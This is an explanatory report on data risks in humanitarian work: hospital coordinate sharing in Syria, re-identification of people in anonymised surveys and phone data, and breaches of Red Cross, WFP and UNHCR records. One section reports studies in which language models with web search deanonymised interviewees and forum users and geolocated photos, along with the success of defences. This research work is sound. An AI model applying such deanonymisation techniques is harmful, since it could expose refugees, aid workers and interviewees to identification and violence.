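| Kafr Nabutha health centre, 7 May | March 2018, Russia only | Building damaged, nobody hurt | "Plausible": Syrian government and its allies |
| Nayrab refugee camp, 14 May | April 2018, the coalition and Turkey | 11 dead, 29 injured | "Probable": armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham |
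| Ariha child protection centre, 28 July | September 2018, Russia only | Front and walls collapsed, one worker slightly injured | "Highly probable": Syrian government and/or its allies |

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was an Islamist armed group strong in the north-west. The Board also found it "highly probable" that the government or its allies had struck a surgical hospital in Kafr Nobol on 4 July. UN News counts five sites that the government and its allies probably attacked; the fifth is a school in Hama governorate. The Board added that its evidence on Rakaya, Nayrab, Kafr Nobol and Ariha was too weak for a conclusive finding.

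The coordinates sent to Russia for the Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha centres were accurate, so a typing error cannot explain what went wrong. Russia had had them for about four, fourteen and ten months respectively. The Board also found no information that fighters were using any of the three centres, although Syria had told the Security Council on 16 July 2019 that terrorists had overrun every health facility in Idlib and that none of them still counted as civilian.

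### Why the list's role remains uncertain

The published summary doesn't establish that Russia gave the coordinates to Syria and that Syrian aircraft then used them to bomb the sites. The Board could not determine whether the Syrian government had ever received the coordinates, and it did not trace how any pilot or commander chose a target.

The pattern of strikes suggests deliberate targeting but doesn't establish it. Two barrel bombs fell on Rakaya on 1 May, one of them about 100 metres from the health centre, and two days later an explosion occurred about 15 metres from the centre. In Ariha, an airstrike landed about 50 metres from the child protection centre on 27 July, and another landed two or three metres in front of it the next day. An air force could have produced this sequence by aiming at those buildings or by bombing the middle of a town two days in a row. At Kafr Nabutha, the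 damage occurred during a ground and air offensive that hit much else.

An attacker could also have found the buildings without the list. The Rakaya centre was in the middle of its village, about 50 metres from the main road, and anyone who lived there could have pointed it out. On the four conditions for harm, the notification records show that Russia had accurate data, but not that the data reached whoever flew the aircraft or that they learned anything new from it.

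The attack on the Nayrab camp was by far the deadliest of the four. Ten people died there that evening, and another died of his injuries 15 days later. Five of the dead were children aged between 6 and 11. OCHA had never sent the camp's details to Russia, and the Board received no information that they had reached the opposition groups it thought responsible. The camp was on the list, but the people who hit it had probably never seen the list. A better explanation for the strike may be that the camp lay about 600 metres from a military airport and that a pro-government militia, the al-Quds Brigade, had a strong presence in both places.

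To find out whether notification raised the danger, someone would need to compare attacks on similar listed and unlisted hospitals in the same districts and months. The Board's cases don't allow that comparison because it investigated only places that had been hit. The national total doesn't allow it either. Human Rights Watch cites a count by Physicians for Human Rights of 578 attacks on at least 350 health facilities between March 2011 and July 2019. Some of these attacks took place before the notification system existed, so attackers could find hospitals without it.

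### Should a hospital share its coordinates?

Dr Hamza Al Khatib ran the last hospital in besieged Aleppo in 2016. A UN representative asked him for its coordinates, but would not promise that the UN would blame Russia if the hospital was bombed. Al Khatib refused to share them. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* reports that he believes the hospital survived because of this refusal. He may be right, but a hospital can survive a siege for many reasons, and his case doesn't show how often hospitals that withheld their coordinates were bombed anyway.

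His decision was reasonable even if he was wrong about its effect. He believed that the air forces over Aleppo were hitting hospitals deliberately. If so, the strikes were not mistakes that coordinates could prevent, and the coordinates might help with the next attack.

The Centre draws the much broader conclusion that the UN helped to facilitate attacks by giving targeting information to the warring parties, and that the Board made things worse by recommending more sharing. It calls the evidence strong, but what it presents is mostly that hospitals were hit after sharing their locations. It also argues that Syria's letter of July 2019 warned the UN how the government would use any location it received. That is a serious point about notifications made after the letter, but of the attacks in the table, only the one on Ariha came after it.

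Other critics thought the Board was too hard on OCHA. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *How a UN Board of Inquiry Failed to Address the Real Problem in Syria* (2020) objected that the Board made more than a dozen recommendations about OCHA's methods but none about holding the attackers accountable, and that it never named Russia as responsible for an attack. In the Centre's view, notification works only when the warring parties are willing to use the information to protect civilians. These critics disagree about how much blame the UN deserves, but both think better forms and maps would not have stopped a party that wanted to hit hospitals.

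The case for notification is strongest where an armed force wants to avoid hospitals but might hit one by accident. From the air, a clinic in a rented house looks like any other house. OCHA held that notification helps the parties meet their existing obligations under the laws of war and does not weaken them. A hospital is protected whether or not it is on a list. Notification also makes it harder for a force to claim afterwards that it didn't know a hospital was there, provided there is proof that it received the message. In Syria that proof was often missing, because nobody had consistently required the parties to acknowledge receipt.

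In September 2019, OCHA began plotting the coordinates on a map and sending the map back to the aid organisation for confirmation. It then gave each notification a reference number, sent it to the parties and asked them to acknowledge it. The Board proposed that OCHA go further by notifying the Syrian government directly, unless an aid organisation objected for security reasons, and by involving the relevant opposition groups. It also recommended listing individual buildings in a refugee camp instead of the whole camp, which makes sense for a place like Nayrab, where fighters and families lived side by side.

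Under the new procedure, an aid organisation could ask OCHA to notify only certain parties, judging each one separately. It might tell a force that makes mistakes but investigates them, and keep the location from one that bombs clinics on purpose. But a recipient can pass the coordinates on. In Syria, OCHA had expected Russia to share them with the Syrian government, so an organisation that trusted Russia but feared the government could not safely notify Russia alone. The choice also depends on how easy the building already is to find.

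### Attacks on aid in Sudan

More recent attacks in Sudan raise the same question. In June 2025, an attack near Kuma in North Darfur killed five members of a World Food Programme and UNICEF convoy bound for El Fasher. Sudan Witness' *WFP/UNICEF convoy attack near Kuma* used satellite images to confirm that the trucks had reached Kuma and parked there. Anyone nearby could see the parked trucks, so an attacker could have found them without any message from the UN.

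On 20 March 2026 an air attack hit the teaching hospital in El Daein, the capital of East Darfur, which the RSF controlled. Dabanga, a Sudanese news outlet, reported that Yale's analysis of satellite images confirmed that Sudan's army had targeted it. Images can show that a hospital was hit and help to establish who hit it. To learn whether a notification played any part in the attack, an investigator would need the message, a record of who received it and the orders given to the aircrew.

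## Can people be found in data that carry no names?

Before an aid agency publishes a household survey, it normally deletes names, phone numbers and ID numbers. The remaining facts, such as a person's age, job and district, may each apply to thousands of people, but together they may fit only one. Someone who knows that person can then work out whose record it is, which specialists call re-identification. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Improving the Management of Sensitive Data on HDX* gives the example of a 24-year-old widow in a particular camp. Her neighbours would probably recognise her from that description.

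### A midwife in a survey

In a hypothetical survey, researchers ask 400 people in two neighbouring districts, Hill and River, whether soldiers have threatened them. Six of the respondents are women who work in health care.

| District | Sex | Age | Occupation | Ethnicity | Threatened by soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Woman | 30–34 | Midwife | Minority | Yes |
| Hill | Woman | 35–39 | Nurse | Minority | No |
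| Hill | Woman | 35–39 | Nurse | Minority | No |
| River | Woman | 30–34 | Nurse | Minority | Yes |
| River | Woman | 30–34 | Nurse | Minority | No |
| River | Woman | 35–39 | Pharmacist | Minority | No |

Statisticians call the first four columns key variables, meaning facts that an outsider may already know and can combine to identify someone. A soldier who knows that Hill's midwife took part can find her row and see that she reported the threats.

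The agency can make her harder to find by merging categories. If it replaces the three occupations with "health worker", she is still the only woman health worker in Hill aged 30–34. If it also merges the age bands into 30–39, her record matches those of the two nurses in Hill. If it then merges the two districts, the records of all six women match.

A table is k-anonymous if every row has the same values for the key variables as at least k − 1 other rows. For these six rows, k is now 6. The soldier has a one-in-six chance of picking the midwife's row, and he cannot tell what she answered because two of the six women reported threats and four did not.

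But all six women belong to the same minority, so he learns the midwife's ethnicity without knowing which row is hers. *Microdata*, sdcTools' guide to protecting survey files, distinguishes this leak, called attribute disclosure, from re-identification. The agency could detect it with l-diversity, a measure Legoupil lists beside k-anonymity in guidance for humanitarian data users. In its simplest form, l-diversity counts the different answers among matching rows, and here the ethnicity column has only one. The agency could delete that column, but then nobody could use the survey to check whether the minority receives its share of aid.

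### How OCHA tests survey files

Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods for measuring and reducing the risk that published data reveal confidential facts about people or organisations. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data uses it on the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX), a website where aid organisations share data with each other and the public.

Under OCHA's *HDX Terms of Service*, a language model scans the files that organisations want to publish, and a member of staff reviews them. If a file has a row for each person or household, nobody can download it until OCHA has assessed the risk. Pouye and Sahlu, writing for the HDX team, explain that staff consider what an intruder might already know and choose the key variables accordingly. Staff then use free software called sdcMicro to estimate the risk of re-identification for each person and for the whole file (the global risk).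 HDX can publish the file if the global risk is below 3%.

A simple version of the global risk is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{f_i}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in the file and $f_i$ is the number who share person $i$'s key variables, counting person $i$. The midwife contributed 1 to the sum before the merging and 1/6 after it. If a survey covers only part of the population, the real risk is usually lower, because people outside the file may match too.

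The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Read the Assessment Results* warns that an average can hide a few people in great danger. In a file of 1,010 people, 1,000 might fall into groups of 100 while the other ten are unique. The global risk would be about 2%, under the threshold, even though someone with the right knowledge could find all ten. HDX staff therefore also look at the individual scores.

When a file fails the risk check, staff contact the organisation that supplied it and may recommend replacing exact values with ranges, deleting some values or altering others. They then measure the risk again and estimate how much information the changes removed. If too much would be lost, the organisation can publish only a description of the file and decide who gets a copy. If the organisation doesn't reply within a month, OCHA makes the file private, and after another month without a reply, OCHA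 deletes it.

The estimated risk of identification depends heavily on what the intruder is assumed to know. The Humanitarian User Group advises making realistic assumptions about what data users could match against a file. An analyst abroad might have a copy of the census, while a respondent's neighbour might know which day the interviewer came to her house. The neighbour might therefore be able to identify her in a file where the analyst could not.

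### Harm to a whole group

The 3% threshold applies to the risk of identifying individuals, so a file can pass and still put a group at risk. Suppose an agency publishes a table showing that 310 of the 320 households in a village belong to a minority. The chance of picking out any one minority household is about 0.3%, but a militia would know which village to attack. If 300 more households from the same minority moved in, the individual risk would fall by about half, while the village would become a more obvious target.

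HDX's terms forbid non-personal data that could endanger groups. That rule is harder to enforce than a ban on phone numbers, which a reviewer can spot by looking at the columns. The Centre for Humanitarian Data acknowledges that information about communities is difficult to detect without deeper analysis. Reviewers also have to know the local conflict, since even a column for home language may reveal which side a family is on.

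### Combining files and following phones

Two files that each pass a privacy test on their own can still expose someone when combined. The agency in the example might release one version of its survey with exact occupations but no districts, and another with villages but only "health worker" as the occupation. If both versions keep the interview date and household size, a reader may be able to match the rows and learn which village the midwife lives in. Several aid organisations often survey the same families, so an agency also has to consider what the others have published.

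Researchers have known for decades that people can be identified in data that carry no names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. They also note that other researchers linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named profiles on a public film site. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes a case from New York in which press photographs showing taxi numbers made it possible to trace celebrities' journeys in a published file of taxi trips.

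Phone location records are especially hard to anonymise because every place a person visits is another detail that can help identify them. A well-known 2013 study of 1.5 million people found that four points, each a place and a time at which someone was present, were enough to single out 95% of them. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) followed this up in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million phone users, with locations recorded by hour and phone mast. Two points singled out 69% of the users, three points 93% and four points 98%.

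Critics had argued that such figures would fall sharply in larger datasets. Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar and colleagues tried his method on a sample of 200,000 phone users. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million users, but the real figure was about 70%. Farzanehfar and colleagues' own model suggests that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. That figure is an extrapolation, but even their lower bound of 22% is far above the 5% risk that OCHA's Centre accepted at the time.

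The share varies from place to place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75% for four points in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, where many people rarely used their phones and so left fewer location records.

### Language models and anonymous interviews

Free text used to be harder to exploit than a table because someone had to read it closely and then search for a person who matched. Language models can now do much of this work. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with identifying details removed. In the interview script for the general workforce, it had promised participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. In an early demonstration of the risk, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), by Tianshi Li, showed that a model with web search could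 link some of the scientists interviewed to their published papers.

According to Lermen and colleagues, Li identified 6 of the 24 scientists tested. In their own attempt, Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 and named the wrong person twice. Both counts rest on the researchers' judgement because nobody had a list of the true names.

Lermen and colleagues selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked a model with web search to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67%), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

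Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. They tested 15 model set-ups, and the best five identified 47–48% of the people. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Someone who takes down a personal web page may therefore remain identifiable.

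Wen and Li also compared defences on 143 of the interviews, each of which at least one of 12 set-ups had identified.

| Defence | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Mask names and similar terms | 62% |
| Mask names and paraphrase the text | 46% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34% |
| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 22% |

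Masking names is common practice, but even with names masked, at least one model set-up identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews. A job, a project and a time span can be as distinctive as a name. Adding false details protected speakers better on average, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details can also lead a searcher to an innocent person, so they are a poor choice in a conflict.

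The instruction had the largest effect, but it offers no protection against someone who leaves it out. It also worked less well than the figure suggests, because in 37% of the cases where a model named nobody, the person's name had already appeared in its search results.

Rewriting revealing details looks more promising than masking names. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested both on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that researchers had already re-identified. After software masked the names, models still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. After a language model rewrote the revealing details, they identified between 0 and 7. The rewritten interviews kept 72–76% of the information that the researchers measured.

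A photograph can reveal where it was taken, even without a caption. *Where or Who* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose models on this task. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66% of 5,000 street images, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 58%. On 4,536 Flickr photos, Gemini placed 24% within a kilometre of the right spot and GPT placed 17%.

Specialised systems had seemed better at working out where a photo was taken, partly because their reference data included other pictures by the same photographers. Without those pictures, the leading system's accuracy on the street images fell from 74% to 47%, and the two general models were more accurate. An agency that crops the village sign out of a photo should therefore also check whether the hills and buildings in the background could reveal the location.

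### Do these studies overstate the risk?

None of these studies observed a real adversary, and several make the task easier than it would often be. To identify someone from a unique phone trail, an adversary needs both the file and a few known times and places for a named person. The language model tests involved people who were easy to find. Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate success in the real world, because people who publicly link their accounts may also share more about themselves. Wen and Li likewise warn against applying their percentages to the general population. When they examined all 1,250 real interviews, only 43 matches, or 3.4%, held up over repeated runs.

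Averaged across the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors in the artificial interviews but only 6% of the actors. A displaced farmer who has never appeared on a website would probably be harder to identify than either. But a lawyer who documents torture, or a lecturer who mediates between clans, may have a public record much like a professor's, which could make them easier to identify.

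The share of people a technique identifies can also fall steeply as the number of candidates grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives the example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The paper's model predicts that it would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. A vendor or researcher who reports only the smallest test would therefore be very misleading.

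Small communities don't get this protection. If a militia already knows that an anonymous speaker lives in a certain village, it has a few hundred candidates and can ask people who know them. Web searches are a poor measure of that danger. For most aid recipients, the published percentages probably overstate the risk from a stranger working online, but they are little help in judging what a hostile neighbour could work out.

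### What blurring protects and what it costs

Instead of withholding its data, an agency can publish a less exact version. For example, a second agency may need to know where to put water points for 200 displaced families spread fairly evenly over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. Exact coordinates would be most useful to that agency, but they would also let an attacker find each family.

The first agency might make locations coarser by reporting only which 5-kilometre square each family lives in. There are four squares, so each family shares one with about 49 others. The drawback is that a water point in the middle of a square could be 3.5 kilometres from a family in its corner. The protection also depends on how the families are spread out, because a family living alone in its square could still be singled out. Some public event data similarly give only a town or province.

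Adding noise means changing the data at random, for example by moving each point up to a kilometre in any direction. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes a version called location obfuscation, which alters locations slightly and irreversibly. In this example, about six families live within a kilometre of any spot, so a published point could belong to any of them. The overall pattern remains, but a point may land on the wrong side of a river. The agency should also move each point only once, because if it drew a new random position every month, a reader could average the positions and get close to the real house.

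Delaying the map would protect families who move on before the agency publishes it, but not those who stay. The second agency would also have to wait to learn where people need water.

Aggregation replaces the points with totals. A single total of 200 families hides every household, and the second agency can use it to work out how much water to supply, but not where. Aggregation doesn't prevent group harm if the table also gives the families' ethnicity. Repeated totals can also reveal individuals. If the number of households with a former fighter rises from three to four in a week when only one family arrived, anyone who saw that family arrive knows it includes a former fighter.

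These methods work better for one location per family than for a trail of movements. Farzanehfar and colleagues report that making phone records coarser in time and space lowers the risk of identification only slowly, because the combination of a person's many points remains distinctive. They suggest that regulators consider banning the uncontrolled release of individual phone trails, even without names, and promote systems that let researchers use the data with stronger privacy guarantees.

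## How has aid data been stolen, seized or handed over?

An aid agency can blur the maps it publishes, but it still has to keep exact names, phone numbers and addresses to deliver aid. Outsiders have obtained such records by breaking into computers, raiding offices and making agreements with the agencies. In most of these cases, there is good evidence that someone else got the data or easily could have, but much less evidence about what they did with it.

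### The attack on the Red Cross tracing service

On 9 November 2021, hackers broke into servers that held the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. The data came from Restoring Family Links, a Red Cross and Red Crescent service that searches for people who have lost touch with their relatives because of war, disaster or migration. At least 60 national societies had collected the data, according to ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

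On 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) established that hackers had broken into the servers it ran. It announced this the next day. The ICRC later explained that the hackers had got in through a critical flaw in a login component (ICRC, 2022). A fix existed, but the ICRC had not installed it in time. Its staff install tens of thousands of such fixes a year.

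Once inside, the hackers posed as legitimate users or administrators, which let them read the data even though the ICRC had encrypted it.

The attackers targeted the ICRC deliberately, writing one piece of code to run only on its servers. They also used tools used mainly by "advanced persistent threat" groups, stealthy hackers who typically work for a state. In *ICRC cyber-attack*, an open letter, ICRC director-general Mardini stressed the attackers' skill but did not mention the missing security patch. The two accounts are compatible, since skilled attackers will also use an easy way in. The ICRC refused to speculate about who was responsible or why, but offered to talk confidentially with the attackers.

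The ICRC took the servers offline and began telling the people affected about the breach by phone, by letter and sometimes by sending teams to remote communities. It was still doing this in June. Most of the people it reached wanted it to keep looking for their relatives. Mardini wrote that while the system was down, staff continued the search at a minimal level using simple spreadsheets. The attack therefore probably delayed news for some families, whatever the hackers did with the data. By June the system was running again with a two-step login, after outside specialists had tested whether they could break in.

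Nobody has shown that the hackers misused the records. The ICRC assumes the hackers copied them, but it received no ransom demand and by June 2022 knew of nobody who had published or traded the data. In February it had been slightly more guarded, writing that it had no "conclusive evidence" that the data had been published or traded and that its security team had looked into reports of the data on the dark web.

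This is fairly reassuring about criminals, who make money from stolen data by selling it or demanding payment. It is much weaker evidence about states, because a security service trying to trace a detainee's brother would have good reason to keep the data secret. The ICRC also declined to say where the affected people live or come from. That was probably the right decision for their safety, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether arrests or threats followed.

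### The food register in Gaza

Families in Gaza can now apply to the World Food Programme (WFP) for food and cash from a phone instead of having to travel and queue. WFP reported in April 2026 that 2,015,000 people there had registered remotely through its People Portal, and that the cost of registering a household had fallen from 12 dollars to 50 cents. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), an open letter from digital rights groups and academics, gives a similar number for the Self-Registration Application, which attackers entered on 14 May 2026.

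WFP told The New Humanitarian, a news outlet that covers aid, that the breach exposed data on about 600,000 households. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* lists the exposed data as names, ID numbers, phone numbers and locations, including neighbourhoods. If those households had three or four members each, the breach covered about as many people as had registered in total.

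The registration form also asked for birth dates, marital status, pregnancies, disabilities, relatives' ID numbers, how many times a family had moved since 7 October 2023 and when it last moved. In June the full extent of the breach was still unknown, so it was unclear whether the attackers had seen those answers too.

WFP told people about the breach in a Telegram message on 31 May, 17 days after it happened. 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), a statement by a Palestinian digital rights organisation, contrasts this with the usual benchmark of 72 hours. The New Humanitarian reported, in coverage that Access Now summarises, that an independent expert had warned WFP of weaknesses in the system two days before the attack. The warning reached headquarters, and staff heard that the problem had been fixed. The attackers got in that same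 day, and WFP took another day or two to notice.

WFP's spokesperson said the agency had acted immediately to shut the platform down, contain the intrusion and strengthen its security. On 2 June it told users it had temporarily disabled the application. WFP had not publicly said who was responsible or how they had got in.

WFP also said it was unaware of any "misuse or exploitation" of the data, but The New Humanitarian reported that by 31 May the agency had not assessed the risk to people in Gaza, which makes its statement less reassuring.

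Access Now argues that these are the kind of data used to target civilians, and that Israel's military already draws on surveillance of Gaza's entire population. If it does, it would learn little from names and ID numbers. It might learn more from a displaced family's current phone number and neighbourhood, but only until the family moved again. Other people could gain more from the file than an army with its own surveillance. For example, a swindler could phone people and pretend to be from WFP, or an armed group could look for a rival's relatives. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so it is hard to judge which of these dangers is most likely.

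The advocacy groups 7amleh and Access Now both reject the idea that people in Gaza freely agreed to give their data. In 7amleh's words, "to register was to eat". Access Now wants WFP to keep the application offline until it has completed a full risk assessment, but says protective measures must not delay essential aid. WFP would find it hard to do both because it helps about 1.6 million people in Gaza each month. If it registered them in person, they would again have to travel and queue during a war, and registration would cost about 24 times as much per household.

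### Refugees' health records

On 4 December 2026 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, announced that attackers had entered its Integrated Refugee Health Information System, which staff use to track refugees' health and nutrition and to plan for health crises. The attackers accessed the personal data of 660,000 people in Bangladesh and ten African countries (Greig, 2026, *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach*). The data included names, email addresses and employment details, as well as health information for 140,000 people.

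Health records can expose people in ways a ration list does not. A note about treatment after a rape could put a woman in danger from her own family, and one about an old bullet wound could make a refugee look like a former fighter. Nobody has reported such harm from this breach, though news of it may make some refugees less open with their doctors.

*UN refugee agency pleads with hackers not to release health data* (Cluley, 2026) reports that UNHCR took the system offline, fixed the flaw and began an investigation. The agency also set up a way for people to ask about their data and promised to inform those affected. Like the ICRC in 2022, it appealed to the attackers not to share or use what they had taken. Cluley doubts that people willing to attack a refugee health database will listen. An agency can do little else once someone has a copy, though, and refugees can't change their medical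 history as they could a phone number.

UNHCR did not say when the attack happened, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers had the data before refugees found out. By 8 December no group had claimed responsibility, and UNHCR said it did not know who the attackers were or what their motives were.

How much data attackers can steal depends partly on how an agency separates its systems. In 2023 hackers attacked the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid charity, but the charity found that they had reached only a stand-alone application for one programme in one country (Norwegian Refugee Council, 2023). The ICRC also said that keeping its systems separate stopped its attackers from reaching other servers. In April 2026 the Norwegian Refugee Council reported another possible security problem but had no confirmation that it had affected any data (Norwegian Refugee Council, 2026).

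### Raids on UN offices in Yemen

The Houthi authorities, who control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the north, began a wave of arrests in June 2024. They detained 13 UN employees and dozens of staff of charities and local organisations, and accused some of them of spying for the United States and Israel. The UN rejected the accusations. That August, Houthi officials entered the UN human rights office in Sanaa and made its Yemeni staff hand over documents, vehicles and the keys to the building.

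A WFP employee died in detention in February 2025. In August 2025 Houthi forces raided more UN premises, including WFP's, and in October they entered a UN compound in Sanaa, questioned staff and took phones, servers and computers. The UN demanded the release of its staff and moved its senior humanitarian official in Yemen from Sanaa to Aden, which the Houthis do not control. By early 2026 the UN counted 73 of its employees in Houthi detention.

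The Houthis seized equipment in these raids, but that doesn't show what data they could read on it. The equipment might have held registration lists, staff files or only old budgets. There is no public proof that the Houthis used data from it to find an aid recipient or a critic.

Encryption protects a seized laptop much less if soldiers have also detained an employee who knows the password. They can also force the employee to explain what a file means and who the people in it are, which a hacker abroad would have to work out alone. An agency can reduce this danger by ensuring that nobody in the country can open the whole register.

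Ordinary aid records can also endanger the employee who carries them, even if they contain nothing about anyone else that the police don't already know. An aid worker's notes on local leaders and open roads can look much like an intelligence officer's, which can lead to accusations of spying.

A new regime can acquire government records on a large scale, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan in 2021.

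### How Rohingya refugees' data reached Myanmar

Since 2016, violence in Myanmar has driven more than 800,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people to whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship. Human Rights Watch (2021) traced how the refugees' data later reached Myanmar through a series of official agreements.

In November 2017 Bangladesh and Myanmar agreed on a procedure for sending refugees home. Bangladesh would check the refugees' details, and Myanmar would then decide who was eligible. Bangladesh had already registered the refugees, but had not recorded enough detail about their families and places of origin. In January 2018 it signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR, and in June the two began registering the refugees together.

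UNHCR's field officers recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives overseas, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR shared much of this with Bangladesh. Every refugee over 12 received an identity card, the Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. UNHCR persuaded Bangladesh to print a commitment on the card that nobody should force the holder to return.

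By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person, and Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people to return. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not helped draw up the lists. But it confirmed that the data on lists sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration and were in analogue form, such as images of thumbprints.

### Did the refugees agree?

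In a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, UNHCR says officers asked refugees "separately and expressly" whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar. It says families who refused still got the same services. One UNHCR official described the question as a box on a consent form that every refugee signed.

The 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed between September 2020 and March 2021 gave a different account. All but one said staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Three said they learned only after giving their data that it might be used for repatriation. The refugees remembered no form, only an officer typing at a computer and a printed receipt in English, which three of the 24 could read.

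One of those three read his receipt back at his tent and found that the officer, without asking him, had marked "yes" in the box for sharing his data with Myanmar. The only refugee who remembered being asked said he had agreed because he needed the card and didn't think he could get it if he refused.

The 24 interviewees were a very small and unusual sample. Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, compared with about one in twenty of all the people whose names it received. Learning this may have affected how they remembered a registration that had begun more than two years earlier. In an AFP story carried by Malay Mail, Belkis Wille, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, conceded that it was hard to generalise from so few interviews. But she said Bangladesh had sent data on nearly every Rohingya refugee in the country, and she found it hard to imagine that all of them had agreed.

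Her argument has some force. About 853,000 refugees were on the joint register, so 830,000 names would leave room for very few refusals. UNHCR said that the vast majority had consented, but not how many had refused. But the comparison is imperfect because Bangladesh began sending names in 2018, before its lists drew on the joint register. It could have used its own earlier registration to get the name of someone who told UNHCR "no". In that case, even if UNHCR's officers had asked the question properly, the answer would have made no difference to the refugee.

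UNHCR's public statements at the time also lend some support to the refugees' account. In September 2018, one of its registration officers said on a Rohingya community radio show that the Smart Card was not associated with repatriation. The officer said Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar, such as people's identities and home villages, but did not mention that Myanmar would use it to decide who could return. In November, when refugees were protesting partly over this issue, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation".

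UNHCR replied that Reuters had quoted the official selectively. It said its staff had consistently explained that Myanmar might receive data to check who was eligible to return, and that this check was separate from any actual return. The distinction is real, but a refugee listening to the radio could easily have concluded that the card had nothing to do with Myanmar.

UNHCR conceded to Human Rights Watch that its staff had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them, and that better counselling might have helped some people understand the process. It had made several risk assessments but not the full data impact assessment its policy required, which reviews possible harm before data are collected or shared. Human Rights Watch objected that these risk assessments did not appear to cover how Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back in the 1970s and 1990s.

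UNHCR still had a serious reason for the exercise. Most Rohingya have no papers proving they come from Myanmar, and a record of their home village could one day help them claim their right to return. The refugees said they wanted to go home once it was safe. This is a good argument for making the record, but a weaker one for letting Myanmar have it when UNHCR itself did not consider conditions suitable for safe returns.

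### What happened to the people on the lists

By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees back to Myanmar. UNHCR said its staff had monitored the effects of the data sharing in both countries and found no harm to refugees or their families.

All 21 of the cleared refugees who spoke to Human Rights Watch had nevertheless gone into hiding in other camps because they were afraid of being sent back. One said his family fled after Bangladeshi security forces threatened to bulldoze their hut. In November 2018, an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to force families onto buses. If UNHCR is right that only the lists from 2019 onwards used its data, those families were on an earlier list that did not use it. But 12 of the 21 refugees were added to the lists in 2019, so the joint registration probably contributed to their fear.

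One man said that his name had also appeared on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group. He worried that Myanmar had cleared him for return in order to arrest him. His account contains no evidence of this, but he had little way of finding out without going back.

The danger also changed after Bangladesh sent the data, because Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and took control of whatever the previous government had received. UNHCR could not recall the lists. Wille told AFP that the authorities now knew the refugees were in Bangladesh, so there was a risk if the situation changed.

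A government can also change its mind about how it will treat the people on a list. In February 2021 a Malaysian minister promised that nobody would be arrested for coming forward to be vaccinated against COVID-19, but in late May the government announced that it would arrest people without valid papers in order to vaccinate them. In June UNHCR's office in Malaysia said it was sharing data on refugees with the government so that they could be vaccinated. Radio Free Asia reported the government's reversal but did not say that the police used UNHCR's data to find anyone.

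### Israel's demand for staff lists

Since 2025, under government Resolution 2542, Israel has required international aid organisations working with Palestinians to hand over staff lists as a condition of operating. Israel says that Hamas and other armed groups have placed members in aid organisations and that it needs the names to find them.

Some aid groups registered under the new rules. According to 7amleh, Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam refused, warning that giving the data to a party to the conflict would endanger lives. At the end of December 2025, Israel announced that 37 organisations would lose their permission to work. In January 2026, Médecins Sans Frontières offered to share some names under conditions, but withdrew the offer within days because it had received no assurances about its staff's safety. Aid groups also challenged the rules in court, and 7amleh still described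 them as contested in June 2026.

Israel's stated reason deserves some weight, because a member of an armed group who worked for a charity could endanger his colleagues and patients, and the charity would want to know. But the charity would have to give Israel the names of all its staff to find perhaps one or two such people, and could not control how else Israel used the list.

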